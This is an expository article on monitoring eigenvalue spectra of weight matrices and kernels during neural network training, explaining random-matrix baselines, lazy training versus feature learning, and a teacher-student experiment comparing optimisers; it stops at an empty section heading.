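# Monitoring Eigenspectra During Neural Network Training: What They Show About Feature Learning

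## What a spectrum is and why training changes it

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The weights start out random, and training changes them in small steps to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. What the network learns is stored in the weights, but a single layer can have millions of them, and one weight means little on its own. Researchers therefore compute the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the weights, usually a few thousand numbers at most, and track how they change during training. Random matrix theory predicts how these eigenvalues are distributed before training, so a departure from the prediction is a sign that training has added structure to the weights. Researchers hope to learn from this whether the network has acquired features, which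 are internal quantities that suit the task and that later layers use to compute the answer.

The practice began with *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018), which compared random matrices with the weight matrices of trained image classifiers, from the early LeNet5 to AlexNet and Inception. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) then tracked the eigenvalues throughout training in small networks, using a task they had designed. They called such monitoring "an essential step toward understanding the training dynamics and feature learning".

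### How a matrix stretches its inputs

Take a layer with d inputs and h neurons. Its weight matrix W has h rows and d columns and turns an input vector x into the vector Wx. If x runs over all vectors of length one, Wx traces out an ellipsoid, because W stretches some input directions more than others. The lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the singular values of W, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … . To each singular value belong two directions of length one, an input direction vᵢ and an output direction uᵢ, and W sends vᵢ to sᵢuᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The whole matrix is then a sum:

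W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is an outer product, a column vector times a row vector. It has rank one, so it responds to a single input direction and produces a single output direction.

For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (1, −1) to itself. It triples the length of inputs along the first direction and preserves the length of inputs along the second, so its singular values are 3 and 1.

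The squared length of the output is xᵀWᵀWx, where WᵀW is a square, symmetric matrix. Its eigenvectors are the input directions vᵢ, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values, λᵢ = sᵢ², which are 9 and 1 in the example. These eigenvalues are the spectrum of W, and their histogram is the empirical spectral density (ESD). They add up to the sum of the squared weights, so the ESD shows whether a layer spreads its total squared weight evenly over directions or concentrates it in a few. It does not show which directions these are, so a matrix that amplifies the right input direction can have the same ESD as one that amplifies a useless direction.

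### The spectrum of pure noise

Before training, W consists of independent random numbers. Suppose they have mean zero and variance one. The average of (1/h)WᵀW over many random draws is the identity matrix, all of whose eigenvalues equal 1, and one might expect a single draw to have eigenvalues close to 1 as well. It doesn't, unless h is far larger than d. In 1967 Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the spread. When h and d both grow large with their ratio fixed, the ESD of (1/h)WᵀW settles on a definite curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law. For h ≥ d it is

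ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2π (d/h) λ) for λ between λ₋ and λ₊, and zero elsewhere,

with edges

λ₋ = (1 − √(d/h))² and λ₊ = (1 + √(d/h))².

If the weights have variance σ² instead of one, both edges scale by σ². If d exceeds h, the formula for the edges still holds, but at least d − h of the eigenvalues are exactly zero.

A random W stretches any input direction fixed in advance by a factor of about √h, but it stretches the direction it amplifies most, out of all those in d dimensions, by about √h + √d. Dividing this larger factor by √h and squaring gives the upper edge, λ₊. For a layer of 1,500 neurons with 1,000 inputs, the eigenvalues of pure noise run from about 0.03 to 3.30, so the largest is about a hundred times the smallest even though the matrix contains no learned structure. For a square matrix they run from 0 to 4. This continuous range of noise eigenvalues is called the bulk.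 A large eigenvalue is evidence of learning only if it lies beyond the edge that noise would produce in a matrix of the same size and variance.

### What a gradient step adds

Training by gradient descent changes every weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, the number that measures the network's error. For a single training example, the change in one layer's matrix is

ΔW = −η g xᵀ.

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and x is the vector of activations entering the layer on the forward pass. The vector g holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, computed backwards from the end of the network. The update is therefore an outer product whose input direction is x. This fact is central to the analysis in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023). For a batch, the update is the average of the examples'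 outer products. After many steps, the weight matrix is its random starting value plus a long sum of these outer products.

In practice, those outer products overlap heavily. If they pointed in unrelated directions, their sum might look as shapeless as the noise it joined. Yang and colleagues computed updates for a layer between two hidden layers of 300 neurons each, in small networks that classified photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They measured each update's stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and which roughly counts the update's main directions. The stable rank stayed below 10, out of a possible 300, even for large batches, both at the start of training and after it.

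For the very first step one can say what the direction is. Consider a two-layer network, with wᵢ the i-th row of W, σ the nonlinear function and aᵢ the output weight of neuron i:

f(x) = (1/√h) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x/√d).

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, studied a network of this kind, up to scaling factors, on random Gaussian inputs. They proved that the first gradient step on W is close to a single outer product of the output weights a with the vector Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ, the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. This vector gives the direction in which inputs and labels correlate. The network's initial output is close to zero, so its error is nearly the label itself, and every neuron moves along this vector, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of its output weight. After the step, the bulk still follows the Marchenko–Pastur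 law. If the learning rate is high enough, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk, and its input direction partly aligns with the linear part of the teacher model, the known function that generated the labels. The proof covers only one step, in the limit where the number of examples, the input dimension and the width grow together, so it explains how structure can first enter a spectrum but not what happens later in training.

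The change that does this can be tiny in each individual weight. In the 1,500 by 1,000 layer with unit-variance weights, the largest singular value of the noise is about 70. A rank-one update with a singular value of 70 has entries of typical size 0.06, compared with 1 for the weights. It adds a third of one percent to the total squared weight, yet it amplifies one direction as strongly as the noise amplifies any direction. Yang and colleagues therefore remark that whether the weights of a wide network "move only a negligible amount" depends on the measure, since a change that is very small in entry size may be large in largest singular value.

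Depending on how the updates accumulate, the spectrum takes one of three shapes, and Wang and colleagues got all three from a single small network by changing only the optimiser and the learning rate:

- an unchanged bulk, where the histogram after training matches the one before;
- a bulk with spikes, where one or a few isolated eigenvalues sit beyond the upper edge;
- a heavy tail, where the density falls off slowly beyond the bulk, roughly as a power law.

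Martin and Mahoney divide the same range more finely, into "5+1" phases. In one of their examples, a 512-by-512 layer of a small fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 develops a bulk with spikes. Before training, the layer's eigenvalues ended sharply at about 3.2, the edge for a square random matrix whose entries have variance 0.8. After training, a bulk of about the same width remained, but several eigenvalues lay outside it, the largest at about 7.2. The stable rank fell by about half, but the sum of the eigenvalues barely changed, so tracking only the overall size of the weights would have revealed almost none of this.

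### Two kernels

The spectrum of W describes one layer and is computed from the weights alone. Two other matrices describe how the whole network processes its inputs. Both are kernels, which assign each pair of inputs a number that in effect measures how similarly the network processes them. For n training inputs, each kernel is an n-by-n matrix with its own spectrum.

The conjugate kernel, or CK, is the inner product of the last hidden layer's activations on the two inputs. For the two-layer network above,

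CK(x, x′) = (1/h) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·x/√d) σ(wᵢ·x′/√d).

It determines what the network can learn if one freezes the hidden layer and trains only the output weights.

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, comes from Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output, taken over all parameters, on the two inputs. The derivative of f(x) with respect to aᵢ is σ(wᵢ·x/√d)/√h, and these terms together give back the CK. The derivative with respect to the row wᵢ is aᵢσ′(wᵢ·x/√d)x/√(hd), where σ′ is the slope of σ. Multiplying and summing gives

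NTK(x, x′) = (x·x′/d) · (1/h) Σᵢ aᵢ² σ′(wᵢ·x/√d) σ′(wᵢ·x′/√d) + CK(x, x′).

The first term comes from training W and the second from training a.

A small gradient step on the example x′ changes the network's output at x in proportion to the neural tangent kernel (NTK), NTK(x, x′). If the kernel stays constant and the loss is the squared error, the error on the training set splits into components along the kernel's eigenvectors, and each component shrinks exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue. The network therefore fits the components with large eigenvalues quickly and the rest slowly.

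Even at random initialisation, neither the conjugate kernel nor the neural tangent kernel follows the standard Marchenko–Pastur law. *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) derives their initial distributions for the case where width grows in proportion to the number of examples. Anyone monitoring a kernel needs that baseline or a measured one, because the baseline for weights doesn't apply.

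### Lazy training and feature learning

A network can fit its training data perfectly without changing its internal representation in any way that matters. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this lazy training. Write θ for all the parameters together and θ₀ for their starting values. Near the start, any smooth model is close to its linear approximation,

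f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Training is lazy if the linear approximation around θ₀ still holds at the end. The gradients then keep their initial values ∇f(x; θ₀), so the NTK stays constant too, and the network is equivalent to a kernel method whose kernel is fixed by the random initialisation.

How much training changes the spectrum of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) depends on how the network is scaled. If the network's output is multiplied by a large factor α, a weight change of order 1/α is enough to fit the labels, and the linear approximation stays accurate over such a small change. Large width can have the same effect. Jacot and colleagues proved that under the usual scaling, where each layer's contribution shrinks as one over the square root of its width, the NTK stays constant throughout training as the width goes to infinity. Each activation changes less as the width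 grows, but together the small changes still fit the labels. Later work found that dividing the last layer by the width instead of its square root makes the hidden layers change even at infinite width.

The difference is easy to see when the features are known in advance. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment from Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons learns from a teacher network of three. With an output factor of 0.1, the 200 weight vectors grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With a factor of 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. One could not have told from the loss curve alone which network had found the teacher's features.

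Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and both were much less accurate in the lazy regime. VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy in ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime, while a ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. The gap probably overstates the benefit of feature learning alone, because the lazy networks could not fit even their training data (61.0% and 55.0% accuracy), which the researchers attribute to a badly conditioned linear problem. They also cite a linearised network with a more suitable design that reached 77.4%, and a method with fixed random features that reached 84.2%. A fixed kernel does well when it suits the task, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that the gain from letting the kernel evolve toward the target is large when the initial kernel is poorly aligned with it.

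In the lazy regime, a network's hidden activations stay essentially as they were at random initialisation, so an investigator who searches them for concepts from the task will find only what a random network already computes. Under feature learning, the hidden layers change to reflect the task, and it makes sense to ask what they represent. Spectra help distinguish the two regimes because the largest singular value of an update limits how far it can move the activations. Yang and colleagues trained networks of increasing width under the scaling of Jacot's theorem and under the scaling that preserves feature learning, and compared each network before and after training. The relative changes in the activations and in the weights' largest singular value both shrank with width under the first scaling and held steady under the second.

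Researchers disagree about how much the term "feature learning" should cover. Simon and colleagues report that all sides agree that, at minimum, the hidden activations on a given input must change from their initial values. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) partly disagrees. It argues that one can define features for the lazy regime that carry correlations between data points and evolve during training, although it accepts that the hidden layer of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer stays random and fixed. Most of this disagreement is about how to use the word. For reading spectra, it is more useful to require that the representation change in a way that reflects structure in the task, because activations can also change through noise or rescaling.

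Real networks fall between the two extremes, and the same model can be near one at one stage of training and near the other later. Simon and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning of language models, the short extra training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose, is close to linear. A fine-tuned model may therefore behave quite differently from the original while keeping largely the same hidden features.

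## One small network trained four ways

We can't easily check what a spectrum reveals about a real network, because nobody knows in advance which features the network ought to learn. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by generating labels from a formula with one hidden direction. They trained the same small network on those labels in four ways. They then compared the final spectra with direct measurements of how well the network predicted new data and how far its weights had turned towards the hidden direction.

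### The task and the network

The training set consists of 2,000 inputs, each a vector of 1,000 independent standard Gaussian numbers. The teacher labels an input x by the formula

y = σ\*(x·β) + (0.2/d)‖x‖² + noise.

Here β is a fixed direction of length one, d is the input dimension, and the noise has standard deviation 0.3. The function σ\* is the softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), shifted and rescaled so that its output has mean zero and variance of about one. To predict well, a network has to find the direction β in a 1,000-dimensional space. Wang and colleagues added the quadratic term to make the teacher harder to learn, but it has little effect. The average of 1,000 squared Gaussian numbers is close to one, so the term is close to 0.2 for every input, and they found the same results without it.

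The student is the two-layer network f(x) from the previous section, with h = 1,500 hidden neurons. Its nonlinear function σ is a rescaled tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off for large inputs. The neurons have no bias terms (constants added to their inputs). All four runs start with the same 1.5 million weights, drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, and train both layers until the loss converges. With about 750 weights per training example, the network can easily fit the labels, including their noise, so a low training loss does not distinguish the runs.

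The number of examples, the width and the input dimension are of similar size, which Wang and colleagues call the linear-width regime. They chose it as a better approximation to real networks than infinite width. They divide WᵀW by d rather than h, so for this 1,500-by-1,000 W the noise eigenvalues extend up to (1 + √1.5)² ≈ 4.95.

### Four runs, three spectra

The runs differ only in the optimiser and the learning rate. Gradient descent computes every step from all 2,000 examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch, which takes less computation but makes the steps noisier. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

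As a benchmark, Wang and colleagues also computed what lazy training would give by finding the smallest weight change that makes the network's linear approximation fit every label.

| Optimiser | Learning rate | R² | Test error | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5.0 | 0.636 | 0.364 | unchanged |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.606 | 0.369 | unchanged |
| SGD | 22 | 0.761 | 0.238 | bulk with one spike |
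| Adam | 0.092 | 0.788 | 0.211 | heavy tail |
| Lazy benchmark | none | 0.681 | 0.319 | kernel fixed at its starting value |

R² is the share of the variation in the labels of unseen examples that the network predicts. A perfect network scores 1, and one that always guesses the average label scores 0. Learning rates of 5 or 22 would be far too high for most networks, but here the factors 1/√h and 1/√d in the network's formula shrink the gradient of every weight in W.

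In the first two runs, the eigenvalues of W, the conjugate kernel (CK) and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) are almost exactly the same after training as before. After gradient descent, the leading eigenvectors do not align with the teacher or the labels. Wang and colleagues place both runs in the lazy regime, but the table doesn't quite support this, because a network that behaved exactly like its initial kernel would score 0.681 and both runs fall short of that. Wang and colleagues add that deciding whether a given network of this size is still equivalent to a kernel method would take deeper analysis. An unchanged spectrum is good evidence that the network has not found β, but it does not identify the function the network has learned.

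With SGD at learning rate 22, one eigenvalue of W leaves the bulk and the rest stay where they were. The same happens in the CK. The input direction of the spike in W lines up with β, so in this run the spike carries the teacher's feature. With Adam, W develops several spikes and a heavy tail, its weights move much further from their starting values, and no single direction lines up strongly with β. Kernel-target alignment is still highest with Adam. This measure is the cosine between a kernel and the matrix of products of training labels, both flattened into vectors, so it depends on all the kernel's eigenvectors together.

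The table gives one figure per run, without error bars. Since the teacher's output has variance close to one, R² and test error should add up to about one, and they do in every row except SGD at rate 0.1, where they add up to 0.975. The gap of 0.027 in R² between Adam and SGD at rate 22 is about as large as that discrepancy, so it is only weak evidence that the heavy-tailed run did better than the spiked one. Both runs beat the lazy benchmark by a larger margin. Wang and colleagues also repeated part of the comparison with ten trials at each of several sample sizes, and SGD with a large learning rate outperformed lazy training as the sample grew.

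The task is also easier than it looks from its formula. Softplus equals z/2 plus a function that takes the same value at z and −z. For Gaussian inputs, the linear piece z/2 accounts for about 92% of the variance. A tanh network without bias terms reverses the sign of its output when its input changes sign, so it can't represent any of the other 8%. The four runs therefore differ only in how accurately they estimate one linear function from 2,000 noisy examples. Fixed kernels can also learn the linear part of a target in this regime, so an R² of 0.788 shows that the network beat its own initial kernel, but not that it did something no fixed kernel could do. Wang and colleagues note that alignment with β does not guarantee a better result than the best kernel method.

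### Why small steps leave the bulk in place

Wang and colleagues observed that the bulk stays unchanged, and they also proved it for gradient descent on W with the output weights fixed. The proof applies in the limit where the number of examples, the width and the input dimension grow in proportion, and it requires the width to be large enough relative to the input dimension.

The argument starts from the NTK, whose eigenvalues set how fast the training error shrinks. At initialisation, the smallest of these eigenvalues stays above a positive constant, which one can write as 4c², however large the network becomes. Every component of the error therefore shrinks at some minimum rate. Let ℓ be the length of the vector of errors on the n training examples. For learning rates η up to a limit that grows in proportion to n, the proof gives

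ℓ(Wₜ) ≤ (1 − ηc²/2n)ᵗ ℓ(W₀), and Σₜ ‖Wₜ₊₁ − Wₜ‖ ≤ 4ℓ(W₀)/c,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. By the first inequality, the training error goes to zero. By the second, it does so before the weights have travelled far. The initial error ℓ(W₀) grows like √n, so the whole path from start to finish has a length of order √n. The weight matrix itself has length √(hd), which grows like n.

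Because the weights move only a short distance, the histogram of singular values barely changes. By a standard inequality, if the singular values before and after training are sorted and paired, their squared differences add up to at most the squared length of the change in the matrix. For W/√d, this total stays below a constant R² that does not depend on the network's size. If R = 2 and 1,000 singular values shared the movement equally, each would shift by at most about 0.06, and by less in a larger matrix. In the limit of large networks, the histogram is the same before and after training. Similar bounds hold for the two kernels.

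The same bound allows spikes. The largest singular value of the noise in W/√d is about 2.2. If the whole movement went into that one singular value, it would rise to 4.2, and its eigenvalue would rise from 4.95 to about 18, far outside the bulk. One eigenvalue out of 1,000 makes no visible difference to the histogram, and none in the limit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result fixes the bulk but cannot exclude outliers. The change they measured may well be concentrated in a few directions. When they trained larger networks in the same proportions, the length of the change in W/√d and its largest singular value both stayed roughly constant, which they take as a hint that the change has low rank.

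They prove a stronger result for the start of training. After any fixed number of steps at a constant learning rate, every individual eigenvalue of W and of both kernels keeps its initial value in the limit, so no spike can appear. This is consistent with the proof by Ba and colleagues that one step can create a spike, because the step in that proof grows with the size of the network.

The theorem does not strictly apply to any of the four runs, because all four trained both layers and three used optimisers other than full gradient descent. In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that the changes in W and the CK stayed within similar limits when they trained both layers, but they could not confirm the limit for the NTK.

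### Raising the learning rate until a spike appears

The SGD run at a learning rate of 22 had a spike in its spectrum that the run at 0.1 lacked, and its R² was more than 0.15 higher. To see how the spectrum changes between these two learning rates, Wang and colleagues trained the same network on the same data at a series of SGD learning rates, each time until the training loss fell below 10⁻⁵. At each rate they recorded the largest eigenvalue of W and the cosine between its input direction and β.

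At low learning rates, the largest eigenvalue of W was at the noise edge and the cosine with β was small. Above a threshold, drawn as a narrow band of rates, the eigenvalue rose above the edge and the cosine increased. The largest eigenvalue of the CK also separated from its bulk, and the leading eigenvectors of both kernels became more aligned with the vector of training labels. At the highest rates, the largest eigenvalue of W was roughly twice the noise edge, and the strongest alignments were around 0.8. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.03 with β.

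This joint change is the experiment's best evidence for interpreting a spike as a learned feature. It resembles a known transition in random matrix theory, where a signal hidden in noise appears in the spectrum only above a certain strength. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) derives such a transition for a linear student and teacher from the step size and the variance of the initial weights.

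Training also proceeds differently above the threshold. At rate 24, the training loss first rose and then fell, while the largest eigenvalues of both kernels grew. Wang and colleagues connect this with the catapult mechanism, in which steps too large for the local curvature of the loss move the network from a steep region to a flatter one. In the run at rate 22, the part of the NTK that comes from training W also shrank, which they interpret as another sign of a flatter solution.

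The same joint transition appeared with full gradient descent, which has no small-batch noise. At the highest learning rate that still converged, a spike appeared in W and its direction aligned strongly with β. The test error improved too, but R² stayed between roughly 0.58 and 0.65 across the whole range of rates, so even the networks with a well-aligned spike did worse than the lazy benchmark at 0.681. An aligned spike is a sign that the network has found the teacher's direction, but predictions also depend on the rest of the weights, which the spike does not measure.

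A spike need not point in the teacher's direction. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, split each neuron's weights into a part along the teacher's direction and a part perpendicular to it, and tracked both during training. Their network had 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons and was trained on 2,000 examples, each used once. The perpendicular part carries no information about the target, but it still developed spikes, with a largest eigenvalue of about 63 against a noise edge of 4. The largest eigenvalue of the full weight matrix is at least as large, so an observer who saw only the spectrum would find a prominent outlier and could easily attribute it to the teacher.

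According to Demir and Doğan, these spikes arise because the updates to all the neurons use the same error on each example, and that error depends on the teacher. The updates therefore push many neurons together, even along input directions irrelevant to the label. In their simulations, networks generalised better when the directions of the perpendicular part stayed frozen. Their network scales its output differently from the one in the four runs, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Their result is still a reason to measure the cosine with β, as Wang and colleagues did, before calling a spike a feature.

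### When a heavy tail helps and when it doesn't

The Adam run had the heaviest tail and the best score. Wang and colleagues tested whether heavy tails are generally good by using a teacher that gives the student more to learn. This teacher averages five functions, each applied to a different hidden direction, and the directions are perpendicular to one another. Both teacher and student use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The training set has 5,000 examples, and the student has 2,500 neurons and 1,000 inputs.

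The three optimisers again produced three different spectra:

| Optimiser | Learning rate | R² | Test error | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 15 | −0.711 | 0.339 | unchanged |
| SGD | 7.25 | 0.454 | 0.108 | bulk with one spike |
| Adam | 0.007 | 0.562 | 0.087 | heavy tail |

With five directions to find, the cosine with a single vector is not enough. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the principal angles between two subspaces, one spanned by the teacher's five directions and the other by the top 100 eigenvectors of WᵀW, which make up the heavy tail in the Adam run. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the span of the top 100 eigenvectors contained all five of the teacher's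 directions, every angle would be zero and every cosine would be one.

The cosines were highest for Adam, and the ranking by angle matched the ranking by test error. But the differences were moderate, and the second to fourth cosines stayed between about 0.3 and 0.5 throughout training. A random 100-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space typically has a cosine of about 0.32 with any given direction, so 0.3 is chance level, and at 0.5 the subspace contains only a quarter of the direction's squared length. It makes sense that SGD got so far with one spike, because the linear part of this teacher depends only on the sum of the five directions, which is a single vector.

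A further Adam run with five hidden directions ended with five large spikes and a heavy-tailed bulk, and the spikes' eigenvectors aligned strongly with the teacher's directions. The network's R² was 0.915. The linear part of an average of ReLU functions accounts for only about 73% of the average's variance, so this network must also have learned some of the nonlinear part, which the network in the four-way comparison could not do.

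Two other results show that a heavy tail can appear without any learning, or in a network that has learned the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues drew the initial weights from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional enormous values, and the CK had a heavy tail before training began. They also used SGD to train a network whose weights developed a heavy tail, but it generalised badly, with a test error of 1.475 and an R² of −0.48, which is worse than guessing the average label.

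From these cases they conclude that their experiments "rule out a causal relationship" between heavy-tailed weights and good generalisation. Earlier studies had found a strong correlation between the two in large trained models. The counterexamples show that a heavy tail is not sufficient for good generalisation. They leave open whether, in networks with ordinary initial weights and sensible training, the same process produces the tail and learns the features. Wang and colleagues suggest something close to this. In their account, a heavy-tailed network generalises better only when the teacher's features lie in the heavy-tailed part of the spectrum. A teacher with many features should produce a heavy tail in a well-trained network, because the network needs many directions to represent them.

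A heavy tail is also not necessary for a good score on the simple task. In further runs, Wang and colleagues swapped the two functions, so that the student used softplus and the teacher used tanh. Adam at a learning rate of 0.002 for 700 passes through the data gave separate spikes, with a strongly aligned leading direction and an R² of 0.760. Adam at 0.09 for only four passes, followed by 100 passes of SGD at a very small rate, gave a heavy tail and an R² of 0.775. AdaGrad, an older, related optimiser, also gave a heavy tail, with an R² of 0.762. These scores are nearly equal, although the spectra differ. Training only the first layer of a wider network, with Adam at 0.001, left the spectrum unchanged and gave an R² of 0.637. Adam produced all three shapes, depending on its learning rate and on which layers it trained, so the choice of optimiser alone does not determine the shape of the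 spectrum.

Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, ran 330 experiments on a very similar task, with a softplus teacher, a tanh student and 1.5 neurons per input dimension. The experiments trained only W and used all the examples at every step. Adam produced heavy tails when its learning rate was high enough, and so did AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Plain gradient descent never produced them at the learning rates Liu tried, even when it created a spike. These results agree with the four runs. To test generalisation, Liu refitted the output weights of the trained networks and compared their errors on fresh data. The error did not fall steadily as the tails became heavier, and the networks with the heaviest tails did not consistently have the lowest error.

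### Limits of the setting

The experiment is easy to interpret because its Gaussian inputs have the same variance in every direction, so no direction stands out in the inputs themselves. Photographs vary far more along some directions than others, and since each update to W is an outer product with the incoming activations, training can strengthen those directions whether or not they help predict the label. A spike in a network trained on photographs may therefore reflect the images more than the task. Such a network also has no known β, so nobody can measure the cosine that made the spike interpretable here. Wang and colleagues saw related changes in the kernels of small image classifiers and a fine-tuned language model, but had no teacher to compare them with.

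The other limitation they name is the NTK parameterisation, which scales the network by 1/√h and makes very wide networks lazy. They note that two alternatives, the mean-field and maximal-update parameterisations, tend to learn features more readily. The learning rates in the tables apply to this scaling and network size, and the threshold has to be found again if either changes. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) develops a theory for these alternative scalings that predicts, layer by layer, when outliers leave the bulk. It concludes that a learning rate carries over from a narrow network to a wide one only if the leading outlier develops in the same way in both.

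## Choosing what to measure and building the random baseline

For a real network, which has no known teacher, interpreting the spectra depends on which matrices the investigator records and on what each matrix's spectrum would look like if it held only noise. Mistakes here are hard to repair after the run ends, because the investigator can't recover checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) that they didn't keep.

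### Four candidate matrices

| Matrix | What it needs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, W | one checkpoint | directions that stand out from the layer's noise | changes too small to leave the bulk |
| Change in weights, W − W₀ | two checkpoints | what training added, however small | whether the addition matters next to W₀ |
| Activation covariance or conjugate kernel (CK) | a checkpoint and a probe set of inputs | how a layer represents those inputs | features that the probe inputs don't activate |
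| Neural tangent kernel (NTK) | a checkpoint, a probe set and the gradient of every parameter | which functions the network would now learn quickly | which layer is responsible, unless one splits the kernel by layer |

Computing weight spectra requires no data, so it can be done even for a model whose training set is secret. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports a weights-only test on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI has published.

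The initial noise in W can hide what training added. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, trained a classifier with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, using a large output factor to push it into the lazy regime. The spectrum of the second hidden layer barely changed, but the layer had learned something, because restoring its initial weights while leaving the rest of the trained network alone lowered test accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%. The learned structure was visible in the change W − W₀, which had a few large singular values with clearly non-random singular vectors, alongside a bulk that looked random.

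For a fine-tuned model, the natural choice of W₀ is the weights before fine-tuning rather than the initialisation. Whatever the choice, the change from W₀ starts at zero, so it has no initial spectrum to serve as a baseline. Thamm and colleagues also found that the spectrum of the change does not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law.

Let H hold the activations of one layer, with a row for each of n probe inputs and a column for each of h neurons. The CK is HHᵀ/h, and the uncentred activation covariance is HᵀH/n. Their nonzero eigenvalues are the same up to the factor n/h, so one can compute whichever matrix is smaller. The usual covariance first subtracts each neuron's mean, which removes one large eigenvalue. Activation spectra can also change from one input to the next while the weights stay fixed. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) uses this to look for false statements in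 a language model's output, by comparing the spectrum of the model's activations with the Marchenko–Pastur law as the model generates text.

The NTK is the most closely linked to learning but takes the most work. A network with many outputs has a separate gradient for each one, so the researcher usually has to pick a single output or a scalar summary.

### What the computation costs

Finding all the singular values of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes a small multiple of 4,096³ operations, or about 10¹¹, which a modern processor can do in seconds. For a language model with 32 layers and seven such matrices in each, this comes to about 2 × 10¹³ operations per checkpoint, far fewer than training requires. The CK takes even less computation, since 2,000 probe inputs require 2,000 forward passes and the eigenvalues of a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix.

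The NTK is a problem of memory. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient at four bytes per number takes 4 gigabytes, so the gradients for 2,000 inputs take 8 terabytes. The finished kernel holds only four million numbers, about 16 megabytes. One can avoid most of the storage by adding up the kernel layer by layer. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one input is an outer product gxᵀ, where g now holds the derivatives of the network's output, and the inner product of two such gradients is

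(g·g′)(x·x′).

For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer and 2,000 inputs, the vectors g and x take 66 megabytes, while the full gradients would take 134 gigabytes. A language model applies each matrix at every position in the text, so the matrix's gradient is a sum of outer products and the formula becomes a sum over pairs of positions.

When the exact computation is too slow, there are three common shortcuts.

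A truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) finds only the largest singular values and their vectors. One multiplies W by, say, 20 random vectors, multiplies the result by Wᵀ and W several more times so that the strongest directions dominate, and then decomposes the small matrix that remains. For the 4,096-by-4,096 case, ten such multiplications take about 3 × 10⁹ operations, roughly 3% of the full computation. This works for finding spikes but gives no information about the bulk.

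Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the whole histogram of a symmetric matrix A, and it needs only products of A with vectors. Take a random vector z of length one. If A has eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ, then for any function f

zᵀf(A)z = Σᵢ (z·vᵢ)² f(λᵢ).

The weights (z·vᵢ)² average 1/n over random choices of z, so on average the sum equals the mean of f over the spectrum. The Lanczos algorithm multiplies z by A repeatedly, say 80 times, and uses the results to build an 80-by-80 matrix. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of this matrix give 80 points and weights that approximate the sum. Averaging over several choices of z and smoothing gives an estimated ESD. For the NTK, each product takes one backward and one forward pass over the probe set, so nothing larger than a copy of the parameters has to be stored. The estimate shows where the bulk and any well-separated spikes are, but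 it blurs detail at the scale of single eigenvalues, so it can't be used to count those just beyond the edge.

Subsampling is the crudest shortcut, and it changes the measured spectrum. Halving the number of probe inputs roughly halves the leading eigenvalues of a kernel and also changes the width of its bulk. Dropping half the rows of a 1,500-by-1,000 weight matrix halves the squared strength of a signal spread evenly over the rows, but lowers the unnormalised noise edge by only 30%, so a weak spike can disappear into the bulk. Anyone who subsamples should use the same sample at every checkpoint and for the baseline.

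### Choices that change the histogram

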